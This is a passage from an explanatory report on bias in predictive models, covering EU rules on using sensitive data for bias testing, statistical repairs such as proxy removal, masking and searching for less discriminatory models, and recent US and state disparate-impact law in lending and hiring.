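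Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so an organisation can test for disparities by either without relying on such an exception.

Estimating ethnicity does not avoid Article 9. In *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, Papageorgiou (2024) argues that an inferred ethnicity is sensitive data even if it is wrong, and that a surname or address becomes sensitive when someone uses it to infer ethnicity. This reading fits the EU court's broad interpretation of the law, though scholars disagree about how far that interpretation should go. Group estimates that are not linked to any individual may fall outside Article 9.

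The EU AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. In January, EU data protection authorities had asked for the exception to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps that requirement.

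Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use sensitive data for this purpose only if

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work,
- it limits reuse of the data and protects privacy with up-to-date methods such as pseudonyms,
- it restricts access to authorised people and documents that access,
- no other party receives or gains access to the data,
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and
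- it records why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions may make good audits difficult. The ban on access by other parties could stop a company from giving the data to an independent auditor. Deleting the data protects privacy, but disparities can change with the population, as they did at DUO, so an organisation may soon need to collect the data again. The exception covers AI systems and models, so it may not apply to scoring rules written by people, such as DUO's.

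The conditions also don't determine whether to ask people their ethnicity or estimate it. Papageorgiou notes that estimation uses more personal data and takes away people's control over how others classify them, while a file of recorded ethnicities is easier to misuse if it leaks. Asking usually gives more accurate results, which matters because the law requires comparing how well the alternatives work.

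The extension to other AI systems and to organisations that use high-risk ones permits testing but does not require it. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

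## Which repairs reduce the discrimination, and at what cost?

An organisation that finds a disparity can remove the proxies, alter them, use the protected attribute in training and neutralise it afterwards, or train many models and choose a less discriminatory one. We can test these repairs on the example of the biased managers, who took 10 points off everyone in group A. The two groups are equally good at the job, so a complete repair should leave no gap between their average predictions.

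### Removing proxies

The most familiar repair is to drop the features that best predict the protected attribute and retrain the model. Ceccon and colleagues note that this is popular and that policymakers may come to expect it. American lenders often use a version called drop-one analysis, in which they remove one feature at a time, retrain, and check how the disparity and accuracy change. Most practitioners who described their repairs to Black and colleagues named drop-one analysis as their main method.

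Removing a feature works well if the bias comes through that feature alone and no other feature can replace it. With a single trait in the managers' data, dropping it removes the whole 3.6-point gap. With twenty traits, dropping one reduces the gap only from 9.18 to 9.14 points, because the penalty on each of the others rises from 0.77 to 0.80 points. An analyst who used drop-one analysis, which removes one feature at a time, would conclude that no single trait matters much. The company would have to drop 19 of the 20 to cut the gap by more than half. One interviewed practitioner called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works, and most thought that complex models needed newer methods.

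Removing features can also make a model less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst's warning that removing features often discards information with a justifiable bearing on the decision. But if the target is biased, a fall in measured accuracy may not mean the model is worse. Dropping the single trait raises the squared error against the managers' ratings from 16 to 25, but the error against true merit falls from 9 to 0, ignoring the 5 points that everyone loses on average.

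Removing a proxy can even widen a disparity if the proxy was helping the disadvantaged group. Suppose a company has unbiased records of performance, which it predicts from a test. Members of group A score 10 points lower on the test than equally good members of group B. Performance has a standard deviation of 10 points. The company also records the trait that 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B share. People with the trait perform better than their test scores suggest, so the regression gives them 5.2 extra points, and the gap between the average predictions for the two groups is 5.5 points. If the company removes the trait because it predicts group membership so well, the gap grows to 8.0 points.

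The evidence from real data is mixed. Removing six unevenly distributed features from the model of overclaimed tax credits substantially reduced the racial gap in audits at little cost, but removing ten features in Gillis's mortgage simulation left a gap. An analyst therefore has to measure the disparity again after removing any feature.

### Adjusting a proxy instead of dropping it

Some features reveal a protected attribute only at extreme values. Someone with 40 years of credit history is almost certainly over 55. A lender that records any history above 15 years as "15 or more" hides the ages of its oldest applicants but can still tell a new borrower from an established one.

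Sharma automates this idea. Let X be the proxy, O the other features and Z membership of the group. The software learns a correction g(O), which it calculates from the other features and adds to the proxy, by minimising

D(X + g(O), Z) + λ × size of g(O).

D measures how much the adjusted feature reveals about group membership, using the highest share of group members in any region of the feature's values, as in Sharma's proxy test. The second term discourages large corrections, and the analyst sets its strength with λ. Training requires data on the protected attribute, but scoring a new applicant does not.

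In the simulations, every feature that had failed the proxy test passed it after adjustment. When a feature strongly predicted the target, the adjusted version kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that removing it would have lost. In the Californian census data, education had failed the test as a proxy for "some other race". Sharma adjusted it too, and used the adjusted version to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The table compares the results for a neural network that learned the correction with those for random noise.

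| Version of the education feature | Highest share of group members | Gain in AUC over removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Blurred with random noise | 19.5% | −0.0003 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjustment clearly preserves more accuracy than noise does, but a flexible enough model could undo it. The final model receives the adjusted feature together with the other features, from which the software calculated the correction. It could therefore learn the same correction, subtract it and recover the original proxy. The features together contain as much information about the group as before, even though the adjusted feature looks harmless on its own. Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses single features and not combinations. The experiments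 also measured only how much the feature revealed about the group and how accurate the model was, not whether the groups' results became more equal.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proposes cancelling the proxy's influence on the prediction instead. Suppose a score is aP + bX, where P is a measure of the neighbourhood and X is income, and each extra unit of P raises income by c. One more unit of P then changes the score by a + bc in total. Setting a = −bc cancels this influence but lets the model keep using differences in income that have other causes. But the analyst has to know how the neighbourhood affects income, and a correlation between the two isn't enough to establish that.

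### Training with the attribute and then masking it

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a less intuitive repair in 2011. The analyst includes the protected attribute when training the model, so that other features don't act as proxies for it, and then assigns everyone the same value for that attribute when making predictions.

In the managers' example, a regression on both group membership and the trait gives group A a coefficient of −10 and the trait a coefficient of zero. The gap disappears if the company then scores everyone as a member of the same group, because either everyone loses 10 points (if that group is A) or nobody does (if it is B).

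Discrimination-free insurance pricing uses an average instead of choosing one group. Let f(x, a) be the prediction for someone with features x in group a. A model that never sees the group effectively predicts

Σ P(a | x) × f(x, a),

where the sum covers all groups. It weights each group's prediction by the probability that someone with those features belongs to the group. This is why people with the trait lost 8 points in the managers' example and people without it lost 2. The discrimination-free version replaces P(a | x) with the same weights for everyone, such as the groups' shares of the population:

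Σ P(a) × f(x, a).

Everyone now loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. The features no longer affect the prediction by revealing who belongs to which group.

Ghili and colleagues developed this approach for yes-or-no decisions under the name "train then mask". Their procedure

1. trains the most accurate model it can, including the protected attribute,
2. gives everyone the same value of the attribute, and
3. adds a constant to all scores, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible on separate data.

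Ghili and colleagues argue that a fair model should never reverse the order in which the full model ranks two members of the same group. The model without the attribute fails this requirement because it rates members of group B with the trait 6 points below equally good members without it. Masking restores the order, and they report that it reduces accuracy only very slightly on several real datasets.

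Their proofs assume that group membership can raise or lower someone's score but doesn't change how the other features affect it. The earlier job test example violates this assumption, because an extra test point was worth 2 points of performance in group A and 1 in group B. The gaps between applicants' scores would therefore depend on whether everyone was scored as a member of A or of B.

Masking also can't remove a bias that another feature already contains. In the hospital example, last year's spending predicts next year's exactly, so neither adding group membership to the model nor masking it changes the predictions, and the two groups' thresholds stay at 7 and 10. If the hospital uses the exact test of need instead, averaging the two groups' predictions gives both a threshold of 8.2, even if other features reveal the group.

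Masking would remove the 10-point difference between groups A and B even if it were real. That may be the purpose of a law that forbids insurers to price by sex or genes, but removing a real difference makes predictions less accurate.

Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, raises the practical objection that the method depends on how much weight the model happens to give the protected attribute. Gillis tested this on American mortgage applications and German credit data using the lasso, which drops features that add little to the prediction. The weights on protected attributes varied from one fitted model to another, which led to meaningful differences in outcomes and disparities after masking. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions* (2021), an earlier summary of the mortgage work, reports that even small amounts of noise changed which features the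 lasso selected.

The managers' example shows why this matters. Suppose the data contain a nearly perfect copy of group membership under another name. Three models could predict the ratings equally well, yet give very different results after masking:

| How the model divides the 10-point penalty | Gap after masking |
|---|---|
| All on group membership | 0 |
| Half on group membership, half on the copy | 5 |
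| All on the copy | 10 |

In a linear model, the analyst could prevent this by telling the software not to shrink or drop the coefficient for group membership. The copy would then have almost nothing left to explain. But Gillis also objects that prediction software sets weights to predict efficiently, and those weights need not estimate how race affects default. This objection to masking is stronger for complex models, where group membership may influence the prediction through thousands of small steps.

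The method also requires data on the attribute for training. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) shows how an insurer could use deliberately inaccurate data from a trusted third party. In the simplest case, suppose there are two equally large groups and the third party switches the recorded group of 20 percent of people at random. A regression of the managers' ratings on the altered records alone would estimate a penalty of 6 points instead of 10. Someone who knows the error rate can divide the 6 by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 to recover the 10 without learning anyone's true group. The paper also provides a method for unknown error rates.

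### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Such models often exist because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose a lender has 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, and half of each group would repay. Both of these models are right about 80 of the 100 applicants:

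| | Mistakes | Approved from A | Approved from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Accepts 10 bad risks from A, rejects 10 good ones from B | 70% | 30% |
| Second model | Accepts 5 bad risks and rejects 5 good ones in each group | 50% | 50% |

Training has many random elements, such as the sample of data and the order in which the software processes it. Repeating the process therefore produces somewhat different models. To search among them, an analyst

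1. decides how much accuracy the organisation can give up,
2. trains many models with different random elements, settings or features,
3. discards those that are not accurate enough,
4. compares the disparities of the rest on data not used for training, and
5. checks the best one on further new data, because part of its advantage may be luck.

The analyst can also compare different types of model, such as regressions and random forests, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes in a case study of mortgages.

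Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, studied how long to keep searching for a less discriminatory model. They trained 5,000 models for each of many samples from three public datasets on income, employment and mortgages. The highest and lowest disparities were often about 20 percent apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the lowest disparity found by only hundredths of a percent on average. Random retraining should produce such shrinking gains, because the chance that the next model beats all n earlier ones is 1 / (n + 1).

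The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues compares the cost of training another model with the value of the expected reduction in disparity. Because this reduction isn't known in advance, the method calculates an upper limit for it from the models trained so far. Once even that limit is too small to justify the cost, the company can stop and has evidence that more retraining was unlikely to help. In the experiments, the rule often trained tens of models more than necessary. This added little expense at $0.00004 per model, but lenders' models cost far more to train. Hays and colleagues used samples of only 3,000 records, and they warn that retraining may achieve less with the much larger datasets common in lending because the models would vary less.

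In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) measured what the search achieves on new data. They picked the least discriminatory of 100 retrained models and compared it with the average of the 100. The table shows results for predicting high incomes in the Adult dataset. The third column shows the change in a measure of usefulness that rises with correct approvals and falls with wrong ones.

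| Type of model and source of variation | Change in disparity, percentage points | Change in usefulness | Search picked the best model on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

All four reductions in disparity were statistically significant. None of the reductions was significant in a smaller German credit dataset, where the groups' results were already similar. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that anyone who makes some effort will almost certainly find a less discriminatory model in practice. The German results suggest that this is too confident if the search only retrains the same type of model. The last column shows that a company can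 search honestly and still reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

Laufer and colleagues examined three further limits:

- **Old data are not enough to prove that an alternative is better.** If no two applicants are identical, someone could write a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in one dataset and equal shares of each group in another. It would have perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but would be useless for new applicants. A court therefore has to judge whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new people.
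- **Very accurate models leave less room for improvement.** Suppose two equally large groups have repayment rates of 60 and 40 percent. A perfect model would approve them at those rates. Equalising the rates requires mistakes about at least 10 percent of all applicants, so no model with equal approval rates can be more than 90 percent accurate. A lender whose model is 80 percent accurate can't use this limit as an excuse.
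- **Finding the very best model can take too much computing.** The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But when the population's characteristics are known, a fast method can come as close to the best as required.

A search that uses the protected attribute directly can reduce the disparity much more than repeated retraining. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, start with the most accurate decisions and reverse the ones that can be changed to reduce the disparity with the least loss of accuracy. Approving someone with a 45 percent chance of repaying, for example, lowers expected accuracy only a little, because the refusal was only slightly more likely to be right. They removed the whole difference in selection rates while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy in the German credit data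 and a set of health records, and slightly more than 2 points in the Adult data. By comparison, choosing the fairest of 40 retrained regressions would reduce the difference in the German data by 46 percent, with a loss of up to 2 points of accuracy allowed.

Dai and colleagues say these figures are a best case, because ordinary training may never find such models. Their procedure accepts people from one group and rejects people from the other who have the same chance of repaying, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. A model that can't see the group may be unable to do this, however it is trained.

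Companies often refuse even small losses of accuracy. Some modellers told Black and colleagues' interviewees that an alternative model scoring 0.49 on a common performance measure was unacceptable if the original scored 0.50. One interviewee pointed out that the same companies let a model get 2.5 or 5 percent worse over time before they retrain it. A few lenders, however, train thousands of candidate models and accept losses of 1 to 2 percent.

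Finding a less discriminatory alternative to a company's model is harder for outsiders than for the company. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward methods require the model itself or much of its training data.

### When a blind model has to produce equal results

Some methods use the protected attribute during training to make the groups' results equal, but the finished model doesn't use it. Masking instead removes the attribute's own effect and leaves any other differences between the groups. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that forcing equal results from a model that can't use the attribute can make it favor people for irrelevant traits.

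The first example uses invented data on 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring depended only on experience. Men had an average of 11 years and women had 5. Women also tended to have longer hair. The method nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience would have been too little to get them hired in the past.

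In a second test, Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science and simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Using the method to reduce the resulting gap turned 43 predicted acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose other characteristics were more typical of men.

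*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method can favour applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields with more men, such as machine learning. A repair meant to help women would then disadvantage a woman in a mostly male field.

Lipton and colleagues prove that for a given pair of selection rates, a blind model cannot be more accurate than the best rule with a separate cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs also keep the order of candidates within each group. The next table compares the two approaches on public datasets. It shows one group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's, so 1.00 means equal rates. The methods in the last two columns have the same accuracy.

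| Prediction, and groups compared | No repair | Blind model with equalising | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Response to marketing, by marital status | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default, by sex | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves, by marital status | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer leaves, by marital status | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

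The blind method's results partly reflect approximations in the tested software, so a better version might come closer to equality, but it would still have to rely on traits that reveal the group. A search among blind models can have the same problem, because the model with the smallest disparity may simply be the one that gives the most weight to a trait like hair length. An analyst should therefore check whether the chosen model ranks people within each group differently from the original model, and whether the changes are justified.

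### Is the repair itself discrimination?

The more effective repairs all use the protected attribute somewhere. *Race-Aware Algorithms* asks whether a designer who takes race into account to prevent bias against Black people discriminates against White people. Some scholars assume so and defend the practice as affirmative action. The paper argues that this defence concedes too much, because it treats the repair as discrimination that needs justification.

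The objection is convincing for masking. In the managers' example, the company uses group membership to find and remove a penalty that group A should never have suffered. Members of group B lose an advantage they had no claim to, and people who differ only in group membership get the same score. Separate cut-offs are harder to defend this way, since two applicants with the same chance of repaying can get different decisions only because of their group.

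However, hiding the attribute from the finished model doesn't always make a difference. Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other features fully reveal the group, a model without the attribute can reproduce any rule that treats the groups differently. They think such a model should be no less suspect than one that uses the attribute openly. It seems more sensible to ask how the attribute affects the decisions than whether the finished model uses it as a feature.

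Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that modellers would hear only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis behind the change. Another lender gave its modellers a tool for estimating bias but limited how often they could use it, because repeated tests could amount to training on race. Other lenders accept using demographic data to choose among finished models. One had trained models to reduce bias directly, which an interviewee said had far more effect than drop-one analysis.

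### Matching the repair to the cause

Adding the protected attribute to the model and comparing different targets, both described earlier, can help identify the cause of a disparity. So can retraining the same model. If the disparity changes each time, searching for a version with a smaller disparity is likely to help.

| Cause | Repair to try first | Main reason it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| One feature carries the bias | Remove it, or cap its revealing values | Other features take its place |
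| Many features pass on a biased target | Train with the attribute, then mask it | Correlated features make the weights unstable |
| A feature and the target share the same bias, like past and future spending | Change the target | Nobody has measured anything better |
| Equally accurate models give groups different results | Search for a less discriminatory model | With a lot of data, the models hardly differ |
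| One group's records are scarce or noisy | Collect better data | The outcome may be hard to predict even with good data |
| People use the scores unequally | Change the procedure for using them | Nobody records how they decide |

A disparity can also remain because the groups really differ in something the organisation needs, such as experience. Removing biased features or masking the protected attribute won't close that gap. Forcing a model that can't see the attribute to close it may make the model reward irrelevant traits that are more common in one group, such as long hair. The organisation can instead use separate cut-offs for each group where the law allows them, or try to reduce the difference itself, for example by training applicants who lack experience, though that takes time and money.

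## What does the law say when the attribute was never used?

Whether an organisation has to make any of these repairs depends on the country, the kind of decision and, in the United States, who is suing. Leaving out the protected attribute usually avoids direct discrimination, but it is no defence to indirect discrimination, which concerns a rule's effects. In 2025 the US federal government set out to abolish liability for indirect discrimination, but several states and the European Union have kept it.

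To compare the rules, this section uses a hypothetical lender whose model predicts default from income, repayment history and postcode. The lender has no data on ethnic origin. It approves 60 percent of majority applicants and 42 percent of minority applicants. If it retrained the model without postcode, it would approve 58 and 50 percent respectively, and the share of its loans that default would rise from 4.0 to 4.1 percent.

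### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The American doctrine of disparate impact dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White applicants, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on job discrimination, regardless of the company's intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

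The plaintiff must first show a disparity. The lender's adverse impact ratio is 0.70. Under federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below four fifths is a rough warning sign, and lawyers often apply the same rule to credit. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 applicants from each group, the gap of 18 points is 2.5 standard errors, more than the two or so that courts usually look for. With 50 from each group, the ratio is the same but the gap is only 1.8 standard errors. The plaintiff must also connect the gap to a particular practice. Here, postcode accounts for 10 of the 18 points, because removing it narrows the gap to 8.

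The defendant then has to offer a business justification. The federal credit rules used to give the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a minimum might exclude more women and minority applicants, but the lender could probably keep it if it could show that income was related to creditworthiness. Postcode predicts default, so the invented lender would probably pass this step, as would almost any lender with an accurate model.

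The third step therefore matters most to data analysts. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, in this case the model without postcode. Under the old credit rules, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". The rules did not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up, so a court would have to decide whether one extra default per thousand loans is too many.

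Claims of age discrimination at work are harder to win. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age, even if the employer never looked for an alternative.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The administration mainly argues that the doctrine pressures organisations to balance their results by race. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending ones. It also directs the attorney general to repeal or amend the disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money. In The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, civil rights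 groups object that the order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions based on the doctrine.

The Justice Department's July 2025 guidance for organisations that receive federal money treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if someone chose or applied it to help or harm people because of a protected attribute. Most of its examples are diversity measures, such as asking job applicants about their "lived experience" or recruiting in areas chosen for their racial make-up. This is the intentional definition of a proxy, close to the test in *Feeney*. It covers a university that picks postcodes to admit more Black students, but not a lender whose software picks postcodes for accuracy.

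The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then changed Regulation B, the binding regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deleted the test and added a statement that the Act does not contain it. The rule still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if the lender designed or applied them with discriminatory intent. Its wording on proxies is nearly the same as the Justice Department's guidance. The Bureau published the rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

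Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that on 7 August the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the credit law, stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

### Does the credit law cover disparate impact?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau's main argument is that the law lacks the kind of wording the Court has relied on to allow such claims under other laws, which refers to the consequences of a practice. The employment laws forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied instead on the law's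 history. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide.

The best reply comes from another section of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers home loans. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race and does not mention consequences either. Yet in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Supreme Court held that section 805 allows disparate-impact claims.

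The Bureau answers that section 805 exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. By contrast, the credit law's exemptions permit, for example, some questions about marital status that could otherwise be direct discrimination. But Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it wrote section 805, as the Bureau concedes in a footnote, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

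Opponents of the rule also cite a provision under which courts setting punitive damages consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau thinks the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as acting on purpose and acting recklessly.

Earlier practice favours the opponents. Two federal appeals courts have held that the credit law covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding the question. The Bureau gives these decisions little weight because none of them analysed the text closely. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other agencies jointly accepted disparate-impact claims, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center,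 which opposes the rule. The Bureau has a reasonable argument from the text, but the similar wording of section 805 makes it far from certain that courts will agree.

The Bureau also argues that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will start making decisions by race, which the credit law forbids and the Constitution may forbid the government to encourage. Critics replied that the Bureau gave no examples. The risk also depends on how a lender corrects the disparity. Setting a separate cut-off for each racial group would be deciding by race, but dropping postcode for everyone would still give applicants with the same income and repayment history the same score, whatever their race.

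The Bureau's reasoning seems to imply that even testing for disparities is part of the problem, because a lender that tests has to consider applicants' groups. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It neither approved nor banned the practice, and said that guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal brought up automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The Bureau replied that proxies and pretexts for discrimination remain illegal, that disparate-impact liability could discourage the use of AI to expand credit, and that any remaining gap in protection is Congress's choice. The point about proxies and pretexts doesn't answer the objection, because a model can learn a proxy that nobody intended to use.

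### The lawsuits against the rule

Two fair-lending organisations and two consultancies sued the Bureau in Washington on 27 May 2026. The consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for disparities, so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule. According to the law firm Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, exceeds the Bureau's powers and is arbitrary, and that the Bureau did not follow the required procedures. They also argue that the Bureau's acting director did not validly hold office. If the court agrees, it could strike down the rule without ruling on disparate impact.

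The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It also challenges the rule's narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and its restrictions on special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in products that use AI.

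In the meantime, the credit law protects lenders who follow the Bureau's regulations in good faith, even if a court later strikes those regulations down. This protection doesn't cover claims under other laws.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and tenants and home buyers can still bring them under the Fair Housing Act. *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) explains that the Bureau's rule ends the doctrine only for the credit law. The housing law also covers mortgages, so the invented lender would still face all three steps if it made home loans, but not if it made car loans.

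Private suits are a limited substitute for public enforcement. A government examiner can demand the files on every applicant, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision and must find a lawyer and get past the early stages of a lawsuit before the company has to hand over data.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how long such a case can take. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and says he got no offers. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because the employers had given it part of the job of choosing applicants.

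In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. They had applied to different employers for different jobs. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the judge found for now that they still had enough in common, because Workday's system had allegedly scored, sorted or screened all of them. Workday can challenge that finding once both sides have exchanged evidence.

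The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case. It cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring software, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Two federal appeals courts have taken this view because the law refers to a person's "status as an employee", which an applicant doesn't have. A judge in Mobley's district had ruled the opposite way in 2017, but Workday argued that the Supreme Court had since undermined that ruling by telling judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claim, according to HR Dive.

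In June she also let claims under California law go ahead. Workday had argued that the state's law doesn't protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state, but she held that it could apply to discrimination at the company's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). After more than three years, these rulings have settled who may sue and under which laws, but not whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

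### State law

Massachusetts has applied disparate impact to a feature much like postcode. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Earnest's model for refinancing loans had used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans soon after repayments begin. Two applicants with the same income, debts and repayment history could therefore get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparities. The settlement requires the company to test them. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the default rate had a sufficient business justification.

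New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, covering employment, housing and home loans, among other things. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. According to the complaint, as described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), a plaintiff in New Jersey can rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants and need not show that a gap is large. A home lender must then prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that the safest response for lenders is to consider race, which federal law forbids.

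The objection to census figures has some merit. A lender's applicants can differ greatly from the local population, so using the population as the benchmark would hold the lender responsible for who chose to apply. Putting the burden of proof on the lender is easier to defend, since the lender has the data and software to look for alternatives and the applicant doesn't.

Other states have rules that explicitly mention proxies. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. California's employment regulations define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. This is close to the simplest statistical definition and just as broad, whereas the federal agencies have chosen the narrowest definition.

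Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. The legislature delayed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 and drops that duty of care. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology plays a material part in an important decision, explain unfavourable results, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and get a human review.

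These rights help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they do little about a proxy. An applicant who learns that postcode lowered their score still can't see how postcode affected other applicants' scores. Human review is not a reliable safeguard either, as DUO's caseworkers showed. But Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to automated decisions.

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The federal government may try to stop them. Trump's order also told the US attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*).

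### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

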